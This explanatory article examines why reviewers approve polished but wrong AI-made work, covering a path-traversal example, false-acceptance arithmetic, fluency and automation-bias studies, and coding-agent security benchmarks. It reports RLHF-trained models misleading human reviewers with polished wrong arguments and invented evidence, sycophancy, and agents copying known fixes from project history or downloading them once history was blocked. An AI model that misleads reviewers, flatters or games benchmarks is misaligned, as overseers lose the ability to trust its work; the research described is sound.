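# Reviewing AI-made code, documents and procedures that look right but are hard to check

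## What does it mean to approve something an AI made?

A person or organisation approves AI-made work by accepting it and letting it take effect. For example, a programmer merges a code change that an AI wrote, a manager signs off a report, or a hospital adopts a procedure that a chatbot drafted. A finished piece of work submitted for approval is called an *artifact*. *Review* comes first, when someone other than the maker reads the artifact, tries it out and asks questions about it. *Approval* is the decision that follows, and people often make it after only partly examining the work.

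In software this is now everyday business. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it, as Kanchwala reported in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). Two years earlier the share was 25%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude writes roughly 90% of the programming tool Claude Code, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Other programmers seem to be in a similar position. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, of whom only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes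 as thoroughly as human-written ones. (CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.)

Google's published account of its own practice is unusually exact about what an approver asserts, because the company splits approval of a code change into separate parts. Another engineer marks the change "looks good to me", which asserts that the code does what its author claims and that other engineers can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone with a qualification in the programming language confirms that the code follows the language's style and best practices. One person often fills all of these roles. The author cannot add the change to the codebase without these approvals. An approval is therefore both a statement about the work and permission to put it into use, and the permission takes effect even if the statement is false.

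A reviewer can judge whether an artifact reads well, whether it matches the request, and whether it is correct. It reads well if it has clear names, a tidy layout and a confident tone. It matches the request if it does what the request literally says. It is correct if it meets its *specification*, a statement of what it must and must not do. An artifact can match the request and still be incorrect, because requests leave out parts of the specification, much of which usually exists only in people's heads.

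*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies what programmers write about review in blogs and on Reddit. It uses the term *surface plausibility* for the polished, clean, idiomatic look of AI-written code. The term also fits reports and procedures, because it describes how correct an artifact looks to a reader who has not tested its content. An artifact is *plausible but wrong* when it passes the checks reviewers applied but still fails at its job.

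### A function that returns the wrong file

Suppose a website gives every user a private folder, and a programmer asks an AI for "a function that returns a file from the user's folder". The AI writes this in the language Python, with a test to go with it:

```python
from pathlib import Path

USER_FILES = Path("/srv/files")

def read_user_file(user: str, name: str) -> bytes:
    """Return the contents of a file from the user's folder."""
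    path = USER_FILES / user / name
    return path.read_bytes()

def test_read_user_file():
    assert read_user_file("alice", "report.pdf") == ALICE_REPORT
```

The function takes the name of the logged-in user and the name of a file, joins them into a path, and returns the file's contents. The test is a *functional test*, an automated check that software does what someone asked. It requests Alice's report.pdf, compares the result with her report, and passes.

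A reader would find little to complain about in this code. The names are clear, there is a one-line description where Python programmers expect it, and the code uses the standard tool for handling paths. But Alice can type any file name she likes, including one that contains `../`, which in a file path means "go up to the folder above".

| File name Alice supplies | Path the function builds | File the computer opens |
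|---|---|---|
| report.pdf | /srv/files/alice/report.pdf | Alice's report |
| ../bob/salaries.pdf | /srv/files/alice/../bob/salaries.pdf | Bob's salary file |
| ../../../etc/passwd | /srv/files/alice/../../../etc/passwd | The system's list of accounts |
| /etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | The system's list of accounts |

This is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and it is usually called path traversal. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, contains a very similar example, in which a social network keeps each profile in a file and opens whichever file the visitor names, without checking the name. The last row of the table has a different cause. When a file name begins with a slash, Python's path tool discards everything before it. The more elegant code is less safe here, because a cruder function that simply joined the pieces of text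 would not have had this second hole.

The function reads well and matches the request as anyone would ordinarily understand it. It is wrong because it misses a second requirement that nobody wrote down. Since the folder is private, the function must never return a file from anywhere else.

A reviewer can't find this fault by reading for style, however carefully, because the fault is a missing line. Nor can the reviewer tell from the function alone that a line is missing, since the same function would be safe in a program whose earlier code accepts only file names from a fixed list. Anyone who judges only the text has to give the same verdict in both programs, and will be wrong about one of them. To find the fault, the reviewer needs to ask which names can reach the function and what must never happen when they do. A reviewer who asks this can find the fault in a minute by trying one name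 with `../` in it.

The remedy is to let the computer work out where the path really leads and only then to check the destination:

```python
folder = (USER_FILES / user).resolve()
path = (folder / name).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(folder):
    raise PermissionError("outside the user's folder")
```

Repairs can also look plausible and be wrong, and MITRE lists several examples. One deletes only the first `../` from the file name, so `../../../etc/passwd` becomes `../../etc/passwd`, which is still enough to escape from a folder two levels down. Deleting every occurrence in a single pass also fails, because removing both copies of `../` from `.../...//` leaves `../`. Another repair checks that the path begins with the permitted folder, but `/safe_dir/../important.dat` passes that check and leads outside the folder. A reviewer who has learned to look for a check would find one in each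 of these versions and might well stop there.

### Counting wrong approvals

A reviewer's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong artifacts they approve, and their *false rejection rate* is the share of correct artifacts they reject. For anyone relying on the approved work, the important number is the share of approved artifacts that are wrong, which depends on both rates and on the share of submitted artifacts that were wrong.

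Let *w* be the share of submissions that are wrong, *b* the false acceptance rate and *a* the false rejection rate. Wrong artifacts that get through make up *wb* of all submissions. Correct artifacts that get through make up (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*). Dividing the wrong approvals by all approvals gives

share of approvals that are wrong = *wb* / (*wb* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)).

Take 1,000 artifacts of which 200 are wrong, so that *w* is 0.2, and send them to different reviewers.

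| Reviewer | Wrong artifacts approved | Correct artifacts approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of both kinds | 180 | 720 | 20% |
| Accepts 90% of correct, 30% of wrong | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| Accepts 30% of both kinds | 60 | 240 | 20% |

If a reviewer accepts 90% of correct work and 90% of wrong work, their approval carries no information, because approved work is as likely to be wrong as unreviewed work. A reviewer who accepts 30% of each looks far more rigorous, having rejected 70% of submissions, but their approval is just as uninformative. Being stricter helps only if the reviewer rejects a larger share of wrong work than of correct work.

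Before review, the odds that an artifact is wrong are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Approval multiplies those odds by *b*/(1 − *a*), the rate at which the reviewer accepts wrong work divided by the rate at which they accept correct work. If the two rates are equal, approval doesn't change the odds. For the reviewer who accepts 30% of wrong work and 90% of correct work, the factor is one third, so the odds fall to 1 to 12, which is the 7.7% in the table. That reviewer also rejects 80 correct artifacts along with 140 wrong ones, so more than a third of the artifacts they reject are correct.

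Much of the dispute over human review of AI code is about this factor. *The End of Code Review* (2026), an essay in favour of handing review to AI systems, argues that people approve an agent's code because it looks correct and the tests pass, and that their review "provides no genuine assurance". Taken literally, that means *b* has risen to 1 − *a*. This might be true of some reviewers and some kinds of code, but finding out requires measuring both rates.

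Reviewers say they have become stricter. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners how they handle *pull requests*, proposed code changes that a project reviews before merging them. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 19.4% said they would block a human-written pull request and 43.9% an AI-written one. These are self-reports, and nobody checked them against actual decisions. Even if they are accurate, they don't tell us the factor. Blocking whenever doubt remains will lower *b* but also raise *a*, and approvals become more trustworthy only if reviewers feel more doubt about wrong changes than about correct ones. They may not, because a wrong change can look as plausible as a correct one.

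The meaning of an approval also depends on how much of the submitted work is wrong, not only on the reviewer's skill. If a reviewer accepts 30% of wrong work and 90% of correct work, 25% of the approvals are wrong when half the submissions are wrong, but only 1.7% are wrong when 5% of the submissions are. An organisation that changes the source of its work, from a trusted colleague to an AI or from one AI model to a better one, therefore changes what its approvals mean, even if the reviewers work exactly as before. It usually won't know by how much, because a false acceptance looks like any other approval on the day it happens. To measure *b*, the rate at which wrong work is accepted, the organisation has to submit artifacts with known faults or wait until faults are discovered.

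### When checking costs less than producing

How far a reviewer can lower *b* depends on how much work checking takes. Finding the solution to a sudoku can take an hour of trial and error, but checking it takes only 27 small checks, one for each row, column and box, and a glance to confirm that the printed clues are unchanged. A reviewer can therefore approve the solution without trusting the solver. *Revisiting the proof of the complexity of the sudoku puzzle* (Hoexum, 2020) recounts that Takayuki Yato showed in 2003 that sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is NP-complete. This means that a solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for solving every such puzzle would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

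Most artifacts are harder to check. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* describes tasks that range from easy to hard to verify. Reading someone else's data-processing program to confirm that it works can take as long as writing it, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Testing a new diet takes years, even though it can be proposed in a sentence. The essay puts a large website at the easy end, since a team of engineers needs years to build one and any layperson can quickly see whether it works. That is true only of the features a visitor can try. A layperson who clicked on report.pdf and received it would not know that Bob's salaries were also available.

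A reviewer can show that the file function is unsafe with one file name, which anyone can confirm by typing it in, but to show that it is safe they have to rule out every possible name. There are about 10^29 possible names of just twenty characters drawn from lower-case letters, dots and slashes, so the reviewer can't try them all. They need either an argument that covers every name at once or a reason to think that the names they tried were the ones that mattered. The maker has an easier job because they can stick to methods whose behaviour is obvious, while the reviewer has to assess whatever they are given.

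Omissions are hard to spot in documents too. An AI might write a procedure for the day an employee leaves that says to close the email account, collect the laptop and cancel the building pass. Each step is right, but if the employee also knew the shared password to the payroll system, the procedure is wrong because it doesn't include changing that password. Rereading the steps won't reveal this. The reader would have to independently list everything the employee could access, which is most of the work of writing the procedure.

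Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, breaks the checking of a scientific paper into finding its main claims, locating the evidence for each, identifying unstated assumptions, testing whether the evidence supports the claims, judging the methods, and keeping track of the limitations. A paper's author works out the structure of the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing, but in Ma's view the effort of checking has not fallen to match. Checking is harder still for someone outside the field. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, describes an office worker who asks a chatbot whether a contract clause is enforceable and gets a confident answer that cites precedents. A lawyer could look up the precedents and see whether they apply, but the office worker would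 first have to learn some law.

The maker of an artifact can, however, reduce the work of checking it. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests spares a reviewer much tedious reading, though someone has to think of the right tests, and those that came with the file function didn't catch `../`. Changing the artifact itself can help more. Where the set of permitted files is small, MITRE suggests giving each a number, so that 1 stands for inbox.txt and 2 for profile.txt, and rejecting any other input. Alice can then no longer supply a path. The reviewer reads a short list and the few lines of code that look numbers up in it, instead of reasoning about 10^29 file names.

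## Why does polished work pass for correct work?

A reader who judged the file function by its looks would approve it, and people may judge this way for several reasons. They may mistake *processing fluency*, the ease with which they take in what they read, for truth. They may also treat polish as a sign of care, which made sense when the same person supplied both. Or they may accept the work because a machine produced it, which is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. The AI's training may also contribute, because a model trained on human approval may become more convincing without becoming more correct.

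The remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. An uglier layout might help readers who trust a text because it is easy to read, but it would not help a reviewer who defers to any output labelled as AI.

### Does easy reading seem true?

In the original experiment, *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. The students more often judged a statement true when its colour was easy to see. Colour has nothing to do with geography, so ease of reading was the likely cause. But the effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

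High colour contrast may not make statements seem truer. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments with statements in high or low contrast. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. Because contrast did change reading speed, a weak manipulation can't explain the null result. After pooling their experiments with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

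Repeating a statement also makes it seem truer, and there is much more evidence for this effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, gathered 182 studies with 31,184 participants. But an artifact under review is usually new to its reader, so this evidence has little bearing on approval. Rhyme is perhaps closer to good prose than repetition is. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, found that people judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" a more accurate account of human behaviour than the same saying ending in "unmasks". The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned readers beforehand.

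There is little evidence that a hard-to-read font would make code reviewers more careful, even if easy reading makes them less careful. A well-known experiment suggested that such fonts help, because participants solved more trick maths problems when the font was hard to read. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 replication attempts and found no effect on the share of problems solved. People were only slightly slower. *A hard to read font reduces the causality bias* (Díaz-Lago and Matute, 2019) found that a hard-to-read font reduced people's tendency to see a cause that isn't there, but this is one positive result on a different task.

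### When polish stopped being evidence

Even if ease of reading has no effect on belief, polish can mislead readers who treat it as a clue to correctness. Suppose people write 1,000 artifacts, and 200 are wrong. Suppose also that careful workers tend to get both the content and the presentation right, so 80% of the correct artifacts look polished but only 30% of the wrong ones do. Now suppose an AI takes over the writing, and the share of wrong artifacts stays the same, but 98% of all artifacts look polished.

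| Who writes | Wrong artifacts that look polished | Correct artifacts that look polished | Share of polished artifacts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 of 200 | 640 of 800 | 8.6% |
| AI | 196 of 200 | 784 of 800 | 20% |

Knowing that a person's work is polished lowers the chance that it is wrong from 20% to 8.6%, but for the AI's work the chance stays at 20%. A reader who trusts polish in both cases will therefore underestimate the chance of a fault in the AI's polished work by more than half. Roughness also becomes less useful for deciding what to check first. Of the 300 rough artifacts that people wrote, 140 were wrong, so a reviewer short of time could start there. The AI produces only 20 rough artifacts, and they contain just 4 of its 200 faults.

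Psychologists explain the fluency effect similarly. According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, people learn from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true, and then use that ease as a clue. If so, an AI that writes fluently about everything would also make that clue less reliable.

Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, tested the effect of polish by asking 903 office workers to review a colleague's proposal for a self-help site that would reduce requests to the IT department. The proposal had two deliberate faults. It had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits rather than by a fall in requests. Atlassian randomly gave each reviewer a rough version, an AI-polished version, or the polished version with an "Early Draft" label and a request for feedback. Reviewers who saw the unlabelled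 polished version were 22% less likely than those who saw the rough one to flag the missing plan, 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure and 18% less willing to offer criticism.

The polished version was harder to read, so ease of reading can't explain this. Reviewers spent 62% more time on it and read it 31% more slowly. Polishing meant adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. It also seems to have made the text longer, because slower reading accounts for only part of the extra time. Some reviewers may have missed the faults among the extra words.

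Reviewers of the polished version were also 1.7 times as likely to agree that the author had put in a lot of effort, though an AI had done the polishing, and 2.5 times as likely to consider the draft nearly final. Adding the label cut the share who saw it as final from 37% to 21% and brought willingness to criticise back to the level for the rough draft. The proposal was worded the same with and without the label, so the reviewers' beliefs about the draft must have mattered. However, the request for feedback may have had the same effect without the label, and Atlassian published no figures on how many faults reviewers found in the labelled draft.

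This is a company blog post, and Atlassian has an interest in the conclusion that customers can keep polishing their drafts with AI if they add a label. It gives relative falls without the underlying rates, so "22% less likely" could mean a fall from 50% to 39% or from 10% to 7.8%. An AI model coded the reviewers' written answers. Managers and people over 45 found about the same number of faults in each version, which Atlassian attributes to experience. Polish also doesn't always win approval, since better commit messages (the notes that describe a code change) did not raise the acceptance of AI-written changes.

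The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in January 2026, using another AI model to mark which of eleven behaviours each contained. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an artifact such as an app, a piece of code or a document. People gave fuller instructions in these conversations than in the other 8,621. They more often clarified their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specified a format (by 14.5). But they less often checked facts (by 3.7 points), pointed out missing context (by 5.2) or asked Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1).

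A chat log contains only what people type into the chat. A programmer who runs the file function on their own computer and asks for `../bob/salaries.pdf` has tested it better than one who asks Claude whether it is safe, but only the question to Claude appears in the log. Artifacts make outside checking easier, since people can run code or send a document to a colleague. If users moved their fact-checking out of the chat in four of every hundred artifact conversations, that would account for the whole 3.7-point fall, even if nobody checked less. Anthropic raises this possibility, and also the possibility that many artifacts, such as screen layouts, contain few facts to check. To settle the matter, someone would have to watch what people do with an artifact after they leave the chat, which more logs of the same kind wouldn't show.

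### Do people defer to machines?

A fair test of automation bias keeps the work the same and changes only who supposedly made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes such a test with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. About half were told that a colleague had given the score, and the rest were told that an AI had. A list beside the exercise marked each of the five answers right or wrong, so teachers could work out the correct score by counting. The correct score was 8 if four answers were right and 2 if only one was. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

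| Score of 5 was | Supposed grader | Average distance from the correct grade |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (correct grade 8) | Colleague | 1.38 points |
| Too harsh (correct grade 8) | AI | 1.58 points |
| Too generous (correct grade 2) | Colleague | 1.93 points |
| Too generous (correct grade 2) | AI | 1.81 points |

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap left by harsh scores was 22% larger when teachers believed an AI had given the scores. This figure is adjusted for the teachers' characteristics and location, and the raw averages differ by about 14%. When scores were generous, believing they came from an AI made no detectable difference.

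The size of the gaps under the human label is more surprising. The score began 3 points from the correct grade, and teachers who thought a colleague had set it ended 1.4 or 1.9 points away, although the same page had the information they needed to correct it. Some may have had their own views about what the student deserved. Still, teachers would have left most of the error uncorrected even if no AI had been involved. The AI label added a little to a general reluctance to overrule an existing score.

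Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers' beliefs about the AI's competence and responsibility. Competence seems an odd explanation, though, because they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, for both harsh and generous scores. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so the ratings may partly be justifications for their decisions rather than the reasons for them.

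Other experiments point away from deference. In the translation study *Human or machine?*, participants gave texts labelled as AI translations an average of 12.35 points out of 15 for quality, against 13.67 for texts labelled as human work. They also made more revisions to the supposed AI translations, 7.48 on average against 6.35. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that on average the predictions did not improve their performance. (Label experiments on code, and studies that track reviewers' eyes, belong with the later discussion of human code review.)

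People who trust a machine too little may still fail to check it thoroughly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers said people used the AI poorly mainly because they were overconfident, acting as if their own information was much more accurate than it was. Such a reviewer might reject good suggestions and also miss bad ones, which is worse than simply deferring to the AI.

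### What training on approval does

Developers commonly train AI models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its prediction becomes a score called the reward. The developer then trains the AI to produce answers with higher rewards. If these people prefer something other than correctness, the reward will include that preference.

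Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much training magnifies such a preference in the case of *sycophancy*, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. An idealised form of the training multiplies each answer's old probability by *e*^(*βr*), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how hard the developer pushes for high rewards.

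Suppose a model can answer a mistaken user in only two ways, by agreeing or by correcting the mistake. If people prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, the standard reward model sets the difference between the two rewards at ln(62/38), about 0.49. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by (62/38)^*β*. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree 40% of the time if *β* is 2, and 64% if *β* is 4. So a mild preference among the raters can become a strong one in the model. The increase is small if the model almost never agreed with the mistake before training. With *β* at 2, agreement goes from 0.1% to only 0.27%.

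The same theorem covers any feature of an answer, so it could be applied to looking finished instead of agreeing with the user. Training makes a feature more common if the answers that have it tend to earn higher rewards. It therefore also makes correct answers more common when raters can recognise correctness. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement over correction and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. Something similar has happened in a released product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

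In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two small models to test whether such training makes reviewers approve more wrong work. One model picked between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

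The reviewers were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with experience in Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Reviewers did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements. RLHF barely improved correctness, but reviewers approved more answers and their false acceptance rate rose.

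| Task and source of reward | Rise in approvals | False acceptance rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. On the questions, the trained model's wrong arguments were more polished, in that they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Its programs were less polished. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers gave up on following them and relied on tests, which could also mislead them. In one example, a wrong program passed every test the reviewer wrote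 but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed the reviewer's first test.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since seriously criticized the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined its code and found that the reward models were never given the story. The model answering the questions received only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, so training could only make its answers sound correct. When they gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

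Wen and colleagues replied that they had realistically designed the judges to have limited information. They have a point, because a reward model without the story resembles a reviewer who approves work they cannot check. But their paper had not mentioned the missing text, and readers took the result to be about ordinary RLHF. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling, and they count this as reward hacking disappearing. That is a demanding definition of reward hacking, since a model can become more convincing while its accuracy stays flat.

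They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the setup cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, so the unreadable programs may also be partly a result of the setup. The experiment therefore shows that training on an uninformed judge's approval can raise false acceptance, but its figures are not a reliable estimate of how much ordinary training does so.

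More recent evidence suggests that training on preferences doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training a model to imitate persuasive text increased its effect on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, but a further stage of preference training added nothing. The researchers had not registered their plan in advance, and changing someone's attitude is not the same as getting them to approve faulty work.

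### Perhaps the output is usually right

It may be rational to check AI output less if most of it is correct. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and finds 70% of faults, and a fault that gets through takes 300 minutes to repair. Checking saves time on average if *w* × 0.7 × 300 is more than 10, where *w* is the share of artifacts that are wrong, so *w* must be above about 4.8%. A reviewer who checks everything when 20% of artifacts are wrong would therefore save time by stopping if that share fell to 2%.

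This explanation fits the fact-checkers who made less effort when the AI was confident, but it fits the other experiments less well. Atlassian's reviewers spent longer on the polished proposal, and Wen's spent longer on the trained model's programs, yet both groups missed more. The Greek teachers only needed to count to five. An AI's good average record would be no reason to keep a score when the list in front of them showed it was wrong.

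The argument also depends on a good estimate of *w*, which reviewers tend to base on the faults they notice. If 20% of artifacts are wrong and a reviewer notices one fault in ten, they will see faults in only 2% of the work. That is below the threshold, so they check less, notice even fewer faults and trust the AI more. An organisation could avoid this by thoroughly checking a random sample and using the result to decide how much to check the rest.

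Even if 2% is an accurate value for *w*, some kinds of artifact are still worth checking, because some faults do much more harm than others. At that rate, the ten-minute check is worthwhile when an undetected fault would do more harm than losing about twelve hours of work. Many bugs do less harm than that, but a function that gives Alice access to Bob's salary file could easily do more.

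## How often is AI-written code that works also insecure?

How much checking AI-written code needs depends partly on how often it contains a hidden, dangerous flaw. To measure this, researchers give an AI a programming task and run functional tests on the result. They then run *security tests* that the AI has not seen, which automatically check whether the software resists a particular misuse. For the function that could return Bob's salary file, a security test would request a name containing `../`. Some researchers instead attack the finished program with ready-made exploits.

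The share of secure solutions can be calculated from all attempts or only from those that work. Suppose an AI attempts 100 tasks, 60 of its solutions work, and 15 of those 60 are also secure. Then 15% of all attempts are working and secure, but 25% of working solutions are secure. The second figure matters more to someone approving code that has passed its functional tests, because they have already rejected the 40 solutions that don't work. Calling the AI's code "85% insecure" would count those 40 as security failures, even though they would not have been used anyway.

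In an early test in 2021, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, complete C and Python code in situations prone to common weaknesses. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) reports that about 40% of the snippets contained at least one vulnerability.

### Tasks built from real mistakes

Programmers now give much larger jobs to *coding agents*, AI models running inside a program that lets them read and edit a project's files and run tests. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks for agents, in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* *Vibe coding* means describing the software you want and accepting the AI's code with little review.

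The researchers started with over 20,000 vulnerability fixes in open-source projects and kept those in Python projects where the programmer had also added or changed tests. For each fix, they went back to the version of the project just before it. One AI agent deleted the flawed feature from that version, and another wrote a request for the missing feature without pointing out the security risk. The project's existing tests became the functional tests, and the tests that came with the fix became the hidden security tests.

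To check each task, the researchers ran its functional and security tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both kinds of test. The flawed version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. People also examined every security test and rewrote those that only one way of coding the repair could pass. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines. A typical task has 67 functional tests but only three or four security tests.

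One task concerns the function that checks passwords at login in Django, a toolkit for building websites. An agent wrote the function to immediately reject logins to accounts that have no usable password, and its code passed the functional tests. But Django takes longer to reject a username that doesn't exist, so an attacker who times the responses can work out which usernames are real. The secure version runs a dummy password check for accounts without a usable password, so that rejections take about the same time.

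The agent with the most working solutions combined the model Claude 4 Sonnet with the program SWE-agent. Its code worked on 106 tasks (57.0%) and was also secure on 22 of them (11.8% of all tasks). The other 84 working solutions, about 79% of the 106, were vulnerable.

Models that write more working code do not necessarily write more secure code. In the same program, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced working code for only 18.3% of tasks, but about 35% of that code was secure, compared with 21% for Claude. Gemini might have solved only the easier tasks, so Zhao and colleagues also compared models on the tasks that all of them had solved. On those tasks, averaged over three agent programs, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's.

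### What newer models score

Those models are now old. Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, tests newer ones on SusVibes and publishes the results as the Agent Security League. The company uses an earlier set of 200 tasks and scores 179 of them. Compagna (2026) explains in *Agent Security League* that the other 21 had unreasonably strict security tests. One test required an error message containing "Spaces are not allowed", so an agent failed if it blocked the same malicious input with a different message.

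The table shows selected results. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists the February to April runs. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports the June run, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) compares the two September runs. The November run comes from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*.

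| 2026 | Agent program and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| March | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| April | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| June | Cursor, Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 29% | 40% |
| September | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
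| September | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| November | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

In September, Fable 5.1 wrote working code for 156 of the 179 tasks. Of those solutions, 67 were secure and 89, or 57%, were not. Haynes compares merging whatever passes the functional tests to flipping a coin. He assumes each solution takes half an hour to read and estimates that, at $100 an hour, reading all 156 would cost $7,800. Generating the whole run cost $672.

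These results also give a false acceptance rate for a reviewer who relies on functional tests alone. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports scores before and after Endor Labs discounted solutions that the model had memorized from its training data. The difference is 12 working solutions, which leaves 167 attempts. Of these, 11 failed the functional tests, 89 worked but were insecure, and 67 passed everything. The functional tests therefore accepted 89 of the 100 wrong attempts, a false acceptance rate of 89%. Of all attempts, 60% were wrong, and 57% of those that passed the functional tests were still wrong. The tests caught so few wrong attempts because the agent also had access to them and could keep editing until its code passed.

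Haynes notes that the shares of secure solutions from Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are 1.4 percentage points apart, although different companies built the models. He suggests this reflects the problem more than a weakness in either model. But each share is based on about 150 solutions, so its margin of error is roughly eight points either way, and the close agreement may be a coincidence.

The November result is harder to interpret. Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the projects' real fixes from training. This was reasonable, since remembering the fix to a public project would not help a model write secure code for a private one. Removed solutions count as failures, which probably explains most of the drop in working code. The removals also make the 57% in the last column unreliable, because the remembered tasks are not a random sample. As a share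 of all tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 36.9%, the same as Endor Labs' current figure for Fable 5.1.

Scores can be far too high if nobody checks whether agents copied existing fixes. SusVibes has its own leaderboard, which mostly covers open-source agent programs and models with public weights, according to Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* In spring 2026, Compagna re-examined its top three entries. The model Qwen3-Coder-Next had scored 48.0% for working and secure code, but in 142 cases the agent had recovered the existing fix, usually from the project's stored history. Discounting those cases cut the score to 1.5%. The other two entries fell from 40.5% and 36.5% to about 5% each. When Endor Labs blocked access to the history in its own tests, some agents downloaded the repaired file from the internet.

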